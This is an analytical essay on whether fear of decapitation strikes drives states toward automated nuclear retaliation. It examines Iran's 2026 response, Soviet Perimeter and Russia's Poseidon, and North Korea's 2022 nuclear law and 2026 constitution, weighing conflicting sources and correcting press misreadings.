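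The retaliation also shrank quickly. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026) counted at least 20 missile barrages against Israel on 28 February and only four over the next day, and interpreted the small, scattered salvoes as a sign that units were struggling to co-ordinate. But American and Israeli aircraft were also destroying launchers, so it is hard to tell from the decline alone whether crews lacked launchers or orders.

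In 2026, people still carried out Iran's retaliation after Khamenei and most of his top commanders had been killed. It came faster than in June 2025, when Khamenei was alive but orders had to come from the top. The comparison is rough because Iran expected an attack in 2026. Still, the 2026 response is the best recent evidence that a state can keep its ability to retaliate by giving officers instructions beforehand.

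Iran's experience has limited relevance to a nuclear state for two reasons. Iran's officers held conventional missiles, which they could fire without anyone releasing a warhead or a code. Their mistakes were also survivable. Iranian forces hit a port in Oman and, according to Reuters, fired on Turkey, a NATO member. A nuclear force whose mid-ranking officers chose targets that freely would be extremely dangerous, and a ruler might reasonably think a machine with one fixed target list was safer.

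Iran's preparations also failed to prevent the attack. In the earlier model's terms, the chance of retaliation was high, but the attackers expected too little damage from it to be deterred. Automating the launch order would not have increased the damage they expected.

### South Korea's plans and the reaction in Pyongyang

South Korea has said openly for a decade that it would strike North Korea's leadership. In September 2016, after the North's fifth nuclear test, South Korea's defence ministry announced Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, a plan to answer a nuclear attack with missiles and special forces aimed at Kim Jong Un and his commanders. South Korea has no nuclear weapons and cannot threaten to destroy the North in return, so it threatens the North's ruler. The plan complements "Kill Chain", a plan to destroy North Korean missiles before launch, and a missile-defence network.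 The army set up a special-forces brigade to target the North's leadership in 2017, and South Korea has since built the Hyunmoo-5, a ballistic missile with a warhead of about eight tonnes for use against deep bunkers.

These threats were probably a major reason for Pyongyang's talk of automatic retaliation, according to 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026). That talk predates the Iran war. In *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (2026), Bennett traces the promise of an automatic launch to a 2022 North Korean law.

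The historian Andrei Lankov nevertheless thinks that events in Iran influenced the constitutional changes North Korea made in March 2026. "Iran was the wake-up call," he said, according to The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, adding that the North's leaders had watched most of Iran's leadership die at once. He acknowledged that automatic retaliation "may have been policy before". If so, Iran gave Pyongyang a reason to restate the policy more forcefully, not to adopt it. Go Myong-hyun, an analyst at a state-funded institute in Seoul, told The Korea Times (2026) that Venezuela and Iran had shown that the American ability to remove leaders was "real and powerful".

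North Korean officials have said nothing so specific. The Korea Herald's *Is North Korean leader rattled by downfalls of Maduro and Khamenei?* reports that the foreign ministry called the attack on Iran a "shameless rogue act". In a speech on 23 March, Kim accused the United States of "state terrorism and aggression" and vowed to make the country's nuclear status irreversible. In June, according to AsiaOne's *Kim says North Korea will exercise its position as nuclear state* (2026), he spoke of "unimaginable, astonishing incidents" around the world and said that acting as a nuclear state was the only way to cope with them. These remarks are consistent with Lankov's reading, but they are equally consistent with Kim feeling vindicated for having built the bomb. GZERO Media (2026) reports that North Korean state media withheld the news of Khamenei's death from the public.

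Kim could even take some comfort from the war. Bennett notes that the United States hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, with unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were, yet the regime survived. He thinks intelligence on Kim will almost certainly never be as good.

### From fear of decapitation to automated launch

The cases give rulers good reason to fear decapitation. They give much weaker support for automated launch as the remedy.

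None of the targets had nuclear weapons. Kim may conclude that nobody would have attacked Khamenei if Iran had possessed them, and that his own arsenal therefore already protects him. The natural response would then be to enlarge it. An attacker might still strike a nuclear-armed state if it thought a quick strike could stop the launch order, but these cases provide no evidence about that.

All of the attacks were also conventional, so a dead-hand system that waits for nuclear explosions would not have reacted to any of them. To cover an attack like the one on Khamenei, its designers would have to drop that condition and rely on loss of contact or reports of the leader's death, and both are poor triggers. Iranian officials at first insisted that Khamenei had survived (Williams 2026, *'Thought they'd never be caught'*), and state television confirmed his death only the next morning. His son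 and successor, Mojtaba, had still not appeared in public four months later. A system triggered by loss of contact could not distinguish a dead leader from one hiding with no telephone and few messengers, so the better a leader hides, the more likely the system is to fire by mistake.

Israel's use of informers could lead a ruler to trust officers less and machines more, but its hacking of cameras and databases could also lead a ruler to distrust any networked machine, especially one that could start a nuclear war.

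The best argument for automation comes from Venezuela. Once the ruler is gone, officers with standing orders can decide to save themselves and negotiate. An automated system would carry out the orders anyway, which could deter an attacker who was counting on a settlement. But Iran's officers did carry out their orders. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* argues that Iran built its system to survive the leader's death, while North Korea built its own on the assumption that this would never happen. Pyongyang could therefore make its system much more resilient by delegating to human deputies before it needed automation.

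### Evidence that would tell the lessons apart

A leader can draw several lessons at once, and most of the signs have innocent or older explanations.

| Lesson | What outsiders might see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Hide better | Fewer public appearances, new tunnels, bans on phones near the leader | Illness, or ordinary caution in a crisis |
| Purge informers | Arrests, sudden replacement of guards and aides | A power struggle |
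| Build more missiles | More launchers, small scattered bunkers, decoys | Plans made before the Iran war |
| Name deputies | Officers holding launch codes, drills that continue after headquarters goes silent | Preparation of an heir |
| Automate the launch | Blast detectors linked to launch communications, tests in which missiles fire with no crew acting | Ordinary warning sensors or backup radios |

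The timing of a change helps show whether events in Iran influenced it. 38 North expects North Korea to add launchers, decoys and smaller bunkers, but Kim has made launchers a priority since at least January 2024, so a larger number in 2026 would be weak evidence of that influence. A sudden change in a practice that had been stable for years would be stronger evidence.

The wording of laws is limited evidence of automation, because "automatically" can describe an officer following a standing order as well as a machine. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* reads the 2026 changes as a way to delegate authority to people if an attack cuts off the centre. The most useful evidence would come from exercises, defectors or intercepted procedures showing whether a missile crew that loses contact with Pyongyang waits, opens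 sealed orders, takes instructions from a deputy, or has no part in the launch.

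## Russia's Perimeter system and Poseidon torpedo

The Soviet Perimeter system consists of rockets that broadcast a launch order, and the sensors, bunkers and procedures that govern their use. It entered service in 1984 according to Raz (2009), or in 1985 according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. The Poseidon torpedo, which Russia says it tested in 2025, automates weapon delivery rather than the launch order.

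Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from a few Soviet documents and from retired officers and designers, who contradict one another. One of the most important sources is Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the rocket forces, who spoke to Thompson (2009) for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*.

### From the first alarm to the command rockets

In peacetime, Soviet launch equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the leadership first had to send a "preliminary command" to open the channels that would carry the order. The General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff probably all had to join the call to decide whether to send it. Because this command did not itself launch anything, they could send it on fairly weak evidence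 of an attack. It also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch later, under certain conditions.

Perimeter was a way to get that later order through. Thompson says the system lay semi-dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. The journalist David Hoffman calls this step the "permission sanction" in his book *The Dead Hand*, in a passage quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. Duty officers would hurry to their posts in hardened concrete spheres deep underground.

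Once switched on, the system would monitor seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. Using several kinds of sensor presumably reduced the risk of mistaking an earthquake for an attack, since an earthquake produces no radiation. If the sensors indicated an explosion, the system would check for a working link to the General Staff's war room. The leadership would keep the launch decision as long as one link worked. If all of them had failed, Thompson writes, launch authority would pass to whoever was on duty in the bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

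The crew could then launch the command rockets, modified SS-17 missiles. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, explains that the rockets would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could launch on this signal without action by the crews at their regimental command posts. Submarines and bombers could probably receive it too, directly or through relay stations.

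People therefore had a role at two points. Leaders had to switch the system on, and a crew in a bunker had to launch the rockets. The crew could delay, try another line to Moscow or refuse. After that, the broadcast reached the missiles in the silos without going through another officer, so Perimeter left a decision that would normally involve many people to very few.

### Conflicting testimony about an automatic trigger

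The American analyst Bruce Blair brought Perimeter to public attention in 1993. A *New York Times* story from that year, quoted in The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, says officials would switch the system on with a coded message. If sensors then detected an attack on Moscow and links to top commanders broke, the system would signal the rockets. The quoted passage doesn't mention any decision by a crew.

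Former Soviet officers and designers interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, disagreed about this. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said that a system was in place that would automatically launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders were dead. Light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it, he said, without anyone pushing a button. Asked about earthquakes, he replied that the system was off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

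Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said that he and his subordinates had designed this trigger but that it "was never realized". By his account, his institute's director and the party official in charge of military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, evidently chief of the General Staff by then, rejected it. Akhromeev did so on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted and the same man who had told the Americans that the trigger existed.

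Andrian Danilevich, a general who helped write the Soviet Union's top-secret manual on strategy, mostly supports Surikov. In *Cold War Interviews*, the transcripts that accompany the same study, he says that the Soviet Union built the command missiles but rejected automatic launch because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. He is not entirely consistent, since a little earlier he described a missile that would signal "automatic use" of the remaining weapons once seismic activity showed a massive strike. The transcriber also could not make out some of his words.

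Yarynich, Hoffman and Podvig all describe a crew that makes the final decision. Podvig also describes how the automatic version would have worked. Under the original plan, a leader who feared an attack would start a timer, and the rockets would launch unless he sent a stop order before it ran out. The planners dropped the timer when deciding to deploy Perimeter, taking into account that the stop order might fail. Podvig also cites Soviet documents from the 1980s about an automatic mode that leaders would activate during high tension and announce to the adversary. The documents indicate that the idea lacked support among top leaders and that the command system never operated this way.

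The Soviet Union probably deployed the command rockets and the bunkers but not the automatic trigger. Surikov's denial that his design entered service is more credible because he had reason to boast that it had. Documents written at the time are also better evidence than an officer's recollection, and the record of Korobushin's interview comes from notes, not a tape. Some of the dispute over whether Perimeter was "fully deployed" may be about whether the name covers only the rockets or the trigger as well.

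However, the accounts that say a person was in the bunker are not fully independent. Podvig relies on Yarynich's book for several of the conditions, and Thompson relies on what Yarynich said in person. Podvig also says that outsiders don't know how much discretion the bunker crew had. The crew would have had much less discretion if they had orders to launch once every condition was met than if they had permission to launch when they judged it right. Perimeter as deployed was most likely a dead-hand system but not an automated launch system, by the definitions used here.

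### What Russian officers have said since 2011

In December 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's strategic missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on duty. According to an Interfax report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, Viktor Yesin, the forces' chief of staff in the 1990s, said in November 2018 that Russia had modernised the system. Yesin, who had left that post more than twenty years earlier, also called the system "functioning", but Warrior Maven points out that it is unclear what he meant by that or by the improvements.

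The Moscow Times (2020) reports that President Vladimir Putin told officials that year to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced" it already was. That fits Yesin's claim, but Putin was speaking about nuclear command in general. Even Yarynich, who knew the Soviet version of Perimeter well, told Thompson he was not sure whether the crew would now use a button, a key or some other switch, because the system was continuously being upgraded.

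Nobody outside Russia can check which missiles now carry the transmitters, whether the sensors work, who can switch the system on, or whether a crew still makes the final decision to launch. Modernisation could mean installing new radios and rockets or removing the crew. The officers' statements are decent evidence that some form of Perimeter survives, but almost no evidence of how automatic it is.

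### The argument that Perimeter calms a crisis

Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, whom Thompson names as Zheleznyakov, argued that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. They said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders as much as American ones, or, in Zheleznyakov's words, "to cool down all these hotheads".

The argument for Perimeter starts from the Soviet Union's short warning time. Podvig explains that Soviet radars detected missiles late because none were close to American launch sites, and that satellites would not have given leaders much more time. A leader who believed that a first strike would end any chance of retaliation would have had to launch within minutes, on the basis of an alarm that might be false. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, because the bunker crew could retaliate if an attack killed him. If the alarm was false, as in 1983, there would be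 no explosions, so the crew would not launch.

This works as long as leaders wait, and the evidence on that is mixed. Podvig says Soviet procedures relied on waiting for nuclear explosions, and that Soviet leaders could accept heavy losses in the meantime. One military document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. But Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet plan was to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders did not trust their command system or their missiles to survive an attack. Korobushin, who was responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, said their main objective was to be able to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack, and that an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. Perimeter was at best an addition to this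 fast launch system.

Russia has since publicly kept open the option of launching on warning. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig warns that such language may only be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. But Yesin said in the same interview that Perimeter had been modernised and that Russia would have to switch from retaliation to pre-emption if American missiles returned to Europe. He evidently did not think that a working Perimeter system made it safe enough to wait for an attack.

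Perimeter may also shift some of the risk of a mistaken launch from the leaders to the crew in the bunker. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have assumed that a single nuclear explosion was an accident and chosen not to retaliate. A crew cut off from Moscow would find that choice much harder, because it could not tell an accident from the start of a war. Thompson doubts that an officer who believed his country had been destroyed would refuse to complete a checklist. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

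A leader who is certain of retaliation might also take more risks in a crisis. No public evidence shows that Perimeter either had this effect or calmed anyone. The claim that it calmed leaders comes from people who worked on Soviet nuclear command and had reason to think well of the system. The Soviet Union kept the system secret from the United States, so during the Cold War Perimeter could have restrained only the few Soviet leaders who knew about it.

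The designers' argument is still good if the only alternative is launch on warning. It is much weaker if a state installs a dead hand and also keeps launch on warning, because a false alarm can still start a war and the dead hand adds a second way to launch by mistake.

### Poseidon

Poseidon is an uncrewed underwater vehicle, a cross between a torpedo and a drone, powered by a small nuclear reactor that would in principle give it almost unlimited range. bne IntelliNews' *Russia tests nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo, Putin says* reports that analysts expect it to travel thousands of kilometres at high speed and strike coastal targets. Cyprus Mail's *Russia tests nuclear capable Poseidon super torpedo, Putin says* (2025) mentions radioactive ocean swells among its possible effects but notes that few details about the weapon are confirmed. The Russian state news agency TASS cited an unnamed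 source in 2018 for a warhead yield of up to two megatons, while some press reports have put it as high as 100.

On 29 October 2025 Putin announced that Russia had tested Poseidon the day before. Navy Leaders' *Russia claims nuclear underwater drone test success* quotes the Kremlin's transcript, in which he said that, for the first time, a submarine had launched the vehicle with a booster motor and the vehicle's reactor had then started and powered it "for a certain period of time". He claimed that the reactor was a hundred times smaller than a submarine's. UNITED24 Media (2025), a Ukrainian outlet, reports that he also said that nothing in the world matched Poseidon's speed and depth and that there was no way to intercept it. He did not say how far it had travelled.

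Three days after that announcement, Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a nuclear-powered submarine. The defence ministry said that it would carry underwater weapons "including robotic systems of various types", according to Janes' *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (2025). The Janes report still described Poseidon as developmental. Russian state media said that the submarine could carry a dozen Poseidons, according to Aris's *Russia launches Khabarovsk nuclear submarine designed to deploy nuclear-capable Poseidon drones* (2025). The other reported carrier, the *Belgorod*, joined the navy in 2022. After launch, a new submarine still needs fitting out and sea trials before it can carry weapons on patrol.

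The evidence indicates that Russia's Poseidon programme has a carrier and at least one claimed powered run, but it does not establish that the torpedo can cross an ocean, navigate accurately at the end of the journey or detonate a warhead there.

### Control after Poseidon's release

People often call Poseidon autonomous, which is probably accurate for its navigation. It would have to steer, keep its depth and avoid obstacles over a very long distance, with nobody on board and no satellite signal under water. Navigating this way doesn't require software that decides whether to start a nuclear war. If leaders order the attack and a submarine crew launches the weapon at a target that planners have already chosen, people have made the decision, just as they would with a ballistic missile.

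A decision to launch a torpedo has to remain right for much longer than a decision to launch a ballistic missile. At 100 kilometres an hour, a torpedo would take more than three days to cover 8,000 kilometres, while a ballistic missile would take about half an hour. While the torpedo was travelling, the two governments could agree to a ceasefire, or the side that launched it could discover that it had reacted to a false alarm.

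Russia has not made public the design choices that determine whether it could stop a Poseidon after launch. Seawater blocks most radio signals. Very low frequency signals carry only short messages and reach only a little way below the surface, so a deep-running vehicle would probably have to rise or trail an antenna to receive one. Poseidon might have no receiver, in which case Russia could not stop it after launch. It might instead need a second order to detonate, which would let leaders send it towards a coast before deciding whether to use it. This design is safer, but an enemy could defeat it by jamming the signal or killing the people who send it.

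Russia could also program the vehicle to wait near its target and attack if signals from home stopped. That would make it a dead-hand weapon with no crew in a bunker, and a broken transmitter could set it off. There is no public evidence that Russia has built this, but a state that feared decapitation would have a reason to want it. An outsider could not tell the three designs apart by watching a test.

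### Decapitation, missile defence and conventional weakness as motives

Russia is an awkward example of a weaker nuclear power because its arsenal is so large. In *Cold War Interviews*, Danilevich said that a tenth of the Soviet arsenal would have been enough to inflict unacceptable damage, so delivering the launch order was probably less assured than having enough weapons survive.

Fear of decapitation is the best-supported motive for Perimeter. Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to seriously fear a decapitating strike in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee official, told Hines and colleagues that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so the leadership in Moscow was their only plausible target. His department considered the early 1980s a pre-war period and kept someone on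 duty every night.

The Soviet Union was also copying the United States. Korobushin said that since the early 1970s the Americans had been developing flying command posts that could send launch orders, and that in 1977 the Soviets developed "a similar but better system". Danilevich said the Americans had command rockets first. So some of the work on Perimeter probably began before the Pershings were an urgent threat, and it might have gone ahead without them.

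Missile defence does not explain Perimeter's origin, because the Soviet Union had already been working on command rockets for years when President Reagan announced his plan for a shield in space in March 1983. Thompson says the plan helped convince Moscow that the United States might start a nuclear war, so it may have strengthened the case for finishing Perimeter. But a dead hand does not help warheads get past a shield, so missile defence is a poor explanation for automating launch decisions. It is a good explanation for Poseidon's underwater route, which might get a warhead past defences built to stop missiles. Putin's boast that nobody can intercept Poseidon fits this purpose.

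Conventional inferiority explains little about Perimeter's beginnings. Korobushin believed that Soviet forces would have crushed NATO in a conventional war in Europe. Danilevich was more worried about a long war, in which he expected the Soviet Union to lose roughly 20,000 tanks a year and produce 10,000 to 12,000, while American factories stayed out of reach. Neither man gave conventional weakness as a reason for an automatic launch system. Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* describes how, after the Soviet collapse, Russia came to treat nuclear deterrence as the cornerstone of its security while its conventional forces decayed. Several early-warning radars were now in foreign countries, and most of the warning satellites were near the end of their lives. These were good reasons to keep and repair Perimeter, but the system already existed by then.

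Russia's history therefore supports a narrower claim than the general theory, which is that even a state with a very large arsenal can want a dead hand if it fears for its leaders. Horowitz is right to focus on confidence in retaliation rather than the number of warheads. But the same fear did not lead the Soviet high command to accept an automatic trigger, even though its engineers had designed one and senior officials had approved it. Danilevich said the generals relied instead on mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy could hardly destroy, and on spreading the power to transmit a launch order across several command centres.

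## North Korea's promise of automatic nuclear retaliation

North Korea announced automatic nuclear retaliation in a law published in September 2022, but it has never shown a system that could carry it out. The Soviet Union, by contrast, built its Perimeter system and kept it secret. North Korea's promise is in an ordinary law, although many news reports in May 2026 said it was in the constitution.

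### The 2022 law on nuclear forces

On 8 September 2022 the Supreme People's Assembly, North Korea's parliament, passed a law replacing a 2013 law that had given Kim Jong Un final authority over nuclear use as supreme commander of the armed forces. *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary by the South Korean defence researcher Lee Sangkyu for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, discusses the three clauses of the new law's Article 3, which covers command.

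The first clause puts Kim in command of the nuclear forces as head of the State Affairs Commission, the state's top policy-making body. TASS's *North Korea legally seals its nuclear status* quotes the law as giving him "monolithic command" and "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. The second clause sets up a nuclear command organisation to assist him, and he appoints its members.

Under the third clause, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the nuclear command and control system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately". Davenport (2022) notes in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance". According to the fuller translation in We Are The Mighty, the strike's targets would include "the starting point of provocation and the command".

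This clause does not mention Kim's death. An attack that endangered the command system would meet the condition even if he were unharmed, while his death from a heart attack would not. The system needs only to be in danger, not destroyed. The clause does require an attack, although SpaceWar reported in 2022 that an imminent threat was enough for an automatic strike.

Another part of the law covers imminent threats and other cases in which North Korea may use nuclear weapons by an ordinary decision. NK News' *Full text* lists five such cases, including a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the leadership, a deadly attack on important strategic targets that North Korea judges "to be on the horizon", and a need to take the initiative in a war. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* contrasts this with the 2013 law, under which a country without nuclear weapons was safe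 from North Korean nuclear weapons unless it joined a nuclear state in an attack. The 2022 law therefore lets Kim strike first in many situations, but requires a strike only in the one situation covered by the automatic clause.

*Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* (Smith, 2022) reports that Kim's speech on the law mentioned Kill Chain, South Korea's plan for pre-emptive strikes. Ankit Panda, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told Smith that the law was basically meant to warn the United States and South Korea that killing the leadership would not spare them nuclear retaliation. Cheong Seong-chang, a South Korean researcher quoted by the Taipei Times (2022), said that Kim "does not need laws to launch a nuclear strike" and that the law served to justify one in advance. The text is therefore better evidence of what Kim wants his enemies to believe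 than of what launch equipment he has.

### What the 2026 constitution adds

The assembly revised the constitution in March 2026, and South Korea's unification ministry released a copy in early May. North Korea's official Naenara website published the text only in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). A South Korean newspaper found that the Naenara text matches the ministry's version (cited in Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*).

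The nuclear provisions of North Korea's constitution are in Article 89. As translated in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, the article makes the chairman of the State Affairs Commission supreme commander, gives him command of the nuclear forces, and provides that he "may delegate authority over the use of nuclear weapons" to a state nuclear command body. The translation contains no clause on automatic retaliation.

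| | Nuclear forces law, 2022 | Constitution, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commander of nuclear forces | Kim (Article 3) | Kim (Article 89) |
| Role of the command body | Assists Kim | May receive authority from Kim |
| Automatic strike | Yes, if an attack endangers the command system | No |
| Subject of Article 3 | Nuclear command | Citizenship |

The Institute for the Study of War calls Article 89 the first North Korean mention of delegation in nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) argues that the 2022 law already provided for delegation, and that the new article probably publicises existing war plans. These views differ less than they appear to. The explicit power to delegate seems new, but a state that promises to retaliate after losing contact with its leader must already have considered who, or what, would act for him.

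Kim doesn't have to use this power and could keep sole authority for the rest of his life without breaking the constitution. The institute's commentary says at one point that under the amendment the chairman "should" delegate, but its own translation of the article has "may", as does North Korea Leadership Watch.

Article 89 may also be older than the March session. According to 38 North's *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (2026), the text released in May combines three rounds of amendments since September 2023. Kim may therefore have approved the clause long before the attack on Iran, which weakens the argument that the attack prompted it. The assembly had already written the policy of building up nuclear forces into the constitution in September 2023, according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023).

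The articles on the chairman and the commission do not say who takes over if the chairman dies. The commission has vice-chairmen, but none of them inherits his nuclear authority. The assembly elects the chairman, but it needs two-thirds of its 687 deputies present to act, and they could hardly meet in the hours after a decapitation strike. Under the constitution, then, delegation would help only if Kim had delegated his authority before the attack. Party rules might fill the gap, but 38 North notes that outsiders have not seen the party charter as it stands after the 2026 congress.

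### How news reports merged the two texts

South Korea's National Intelligence Service briefed lawmakers on the new constitution on 7 May 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *NIS*, based on two lawmakers' accounts of it, mentions Kim's nuclear authority but no automatic strike. It also gets the delegation backwards, reporting that the constitution delegates nuclear authority to Kim.

Two days later, *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) repeated a *Telegraph* report that the constitution now required a nuclear strike if an enemy assassinated Kim. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* called the requirement a "Dead Man's Switch".

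The report in The News International suggests how the mistake arose. It first describes a change to the constitution, then quotes what it calls "the revised Article 3 of the nuclear policy law", which is separate from the constitution. Article 3 of the constitution defines who is a citizen and promises citizens protection wherever they live. *Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)*, translated by the Pyongyang Examiner (2026), agrees with North Korea Leadership Watch on this.

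Bulin makes the same mistake in his headline, *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, but his article distinguishes the constitution from the law. The passage he quotes from the law closely matches the 2022 wording, so there is no sign that North Korea rewrote the automatic clause in 2026. The error made a threat more than three years old look like a response to Khamenei's death.

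### Four meanings of "automatically"

The law does not specify whether an "automatic" strike means only that Kim makes no further decision, or that nobody does. The word is compatible with at least four arrangements.

The least dramatic reading of the promise is that crews would follow a plan that sets their targets in advance, and the clause does mention such a plan. But all nuclear forces prepare these plans, and something still has to trigger them, so the promise must mean more than that.

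Kim might also have given his officers a standing order to carry out the plan once the condition is met. This fits both the compulsory "shall" and the vague condition. He could tell an officer to fire if the command system is in danger and leave the officer to judge what that means. An engineer automating the launch would have to replace the phrase with something measurable, such as thirty minutes of silence on every line to Pyongyang. Choosing targets also takes judgement, because planners can list enemy headquarters years ahead but can only guess where an attack will start.

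Pre-delegation would give a senior official or group the authority to decide whether to retaliate, rather than an order to do so. Panda told Smith in 2022 that he expected this kind of arrangement for the time being. He suggested, for example, that the first secretary of the Workers' Party might confirm that Kim had died in a conflict and thereby authorise the release of nuclear weapons. He thought a technical dead hand was unlikely at that stage.

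Lee disagreed, and in his APLN commentary called delegation perhaps "an excessive interpretation" of the clause. He thought North Korea more likely had a machine like Perimeter in mind. Article 89 has since provided evidence for delegation. The comparison with Perimeter is also weaker support for a machine than he supposed. He describes the Soviet system as launching by itself, but the best evidence is that a crew in a bunker made the final decision, so a faithful North Korean copy would still have a person in it. Lee expected North Korea to try to build such a system "in the long term", depending on its technology.

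The most likely arrangement combines a fixed plan with people who have orders or authority to carry it out if Kim cannot. This would reconcile the 2022 clause with Article 89, since Kim could delegate to the command body in a crisis and that body could then start the plan. Nobody outside North Korea knows how much choice these people would have, or whether launcher crews also have such orders or authority.

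The case that a machine would launch the retaliation rests on the word "automatically" and on Lee's inference. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Kim told the party congress in February 2026 to develop AI and space technology for national defence, but this was a general instruction. Using AI to guide drones or sort intelligence has little to do with launching nuclear weapons. No publicly known test, photograph or defector's account shows sensors connected to North Korean launch communications.

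This absence proves little in such a closed country. It is slightly stronger evidence than it would have been in the Soviet case, though, because Kim wants his enemies to believe the threat and usually shows off new weapons.

### Command drills and the units that fire

Nautilus Institute's *DPRK's NC3 System*, written before the 2022 law, found no official North Korean statement about the command system beyond the 2013 law, and little civilian research. It could not determine whether North Korea had finished such a system or was still building one.

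State media have since named the system "Haekbangasoe", which means "nuclear trigger", and describe it as a way of managing the whole nuclear force. In April 2024 the state news agency KCNA reported the first drill to use it. After an alert called the "Volcano Alarm", units with truck-mounted 600-millimetre rocket launchers switched to a nuclear counterattack posture and fired four rockets at an island target 352 kilometres away while Kim watched.

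Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, describes simulated nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts. He thinks they show advanced skill in command, authenticating orders and handling warheads in wartime. This seems generous, given that North Korea stages the drills and chooses what to report. A drill that Kim supervises in person can show that his orders reach a launch unit, but not how units would act in the case the law covers, when they may be unable to receive his orders.

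Outsiders also do not know how a launch order would reach launch units. Lee suggests in his APLN commentary that planners in the command organisation would send release codes directly to the units. If so, a dead-hand system would have to send the codes as well as the order, unless Kim had accepted the risk of giving them to crews in advance.

Communications matter more as the arsenal grows. Han estimates that North Korea had about 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026 and could produce enough material for another 7 to 18 a year. These estimates depend on assumptions about fuel production and warhead design, and they don't show how many warheads are ready to fire. North Korea has also been adding short-range ballistic missiles and cruise missiles for use against South Korea.

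Spreading more weapons across more places makes them harder to destroy but also easier to cut off from central command. The Institute for the Study of War warns that launchers hiding in remote areas may lose contact and take no part in retaliation. In the earlier model's terms, North Korea is improving its weapons' chance of survival, which leaves the launch order as the more likely point of failure. A dead hand could address that weakness, but so could giving officers standing orders. The institute regards the option to delegate as necessary but probably not enough, since it would not restore lost radio contact.

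### What a North Korean dead hand could detect

North Korea would have trouble automating a launch on warning. Lee describes its early-warning system as weak. The reconnaissance satellite it put into orbit in November 2023 was built to take pictures, and North Korea has no known satellites that can detect the heat of a missile launch. It would have to rely mostly on ground radar, and a ballistic missile fired from South Korea can reach Pyongyang within minutes. Even perfect radar tracking would not show whether an American missile carried a nuclear warhead.

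Detecting nuclear explosions is easier, because the kinds of sensor Perimeter used are old technology that North Korea could buy or build. But these sensors would not react to the attack South Korea plans against the North's leaders, which relies on conventional weapons.

The law's automatic clause covers this kind of attack, because it refers to an attack by hostile forces without requiring it to be nuclear. Elsewhere the law, as quoted by SpaceWar, expressly allows nuclear use after a "non-nuclear attack" on the leadership or the nuclear command organisation. A machine built to carry out this promise would have to react to much weaker signals than Perimeter's. A conventional warhead produces no nuclear radiation, and on a seismometer the blast may look like a quarry explosion or an accident in an ammunition store. Headquarters could fall silent because the leaders were dead, but also because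 of a flood, a power cut or a damaged cable.

Requiring both a blast and a loss of contact would prevent many false alarms in peacetime, but it would help much less in a conventional war, when explosions and broken communication lines would be common.

Suppose North Korea shells a South Korean island, and South Korea responds by bombing the artillery and a nearby communications site, intending to go no further. North Korea is poor and may not be able to afford separate networks, so the site could plausibly also carry orders to nuclear units. In that case, South Korea would have unintentionally attacked the nuclear command system. Kim, alive in Pyongyang, might see that the raid was limited and hold back. But a machine at a missile base would detect explosions and a dead line, just as it would if he had been killed. Hacking or jamming could create a similar problem, because the clause requires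 an attack but not an explosion.

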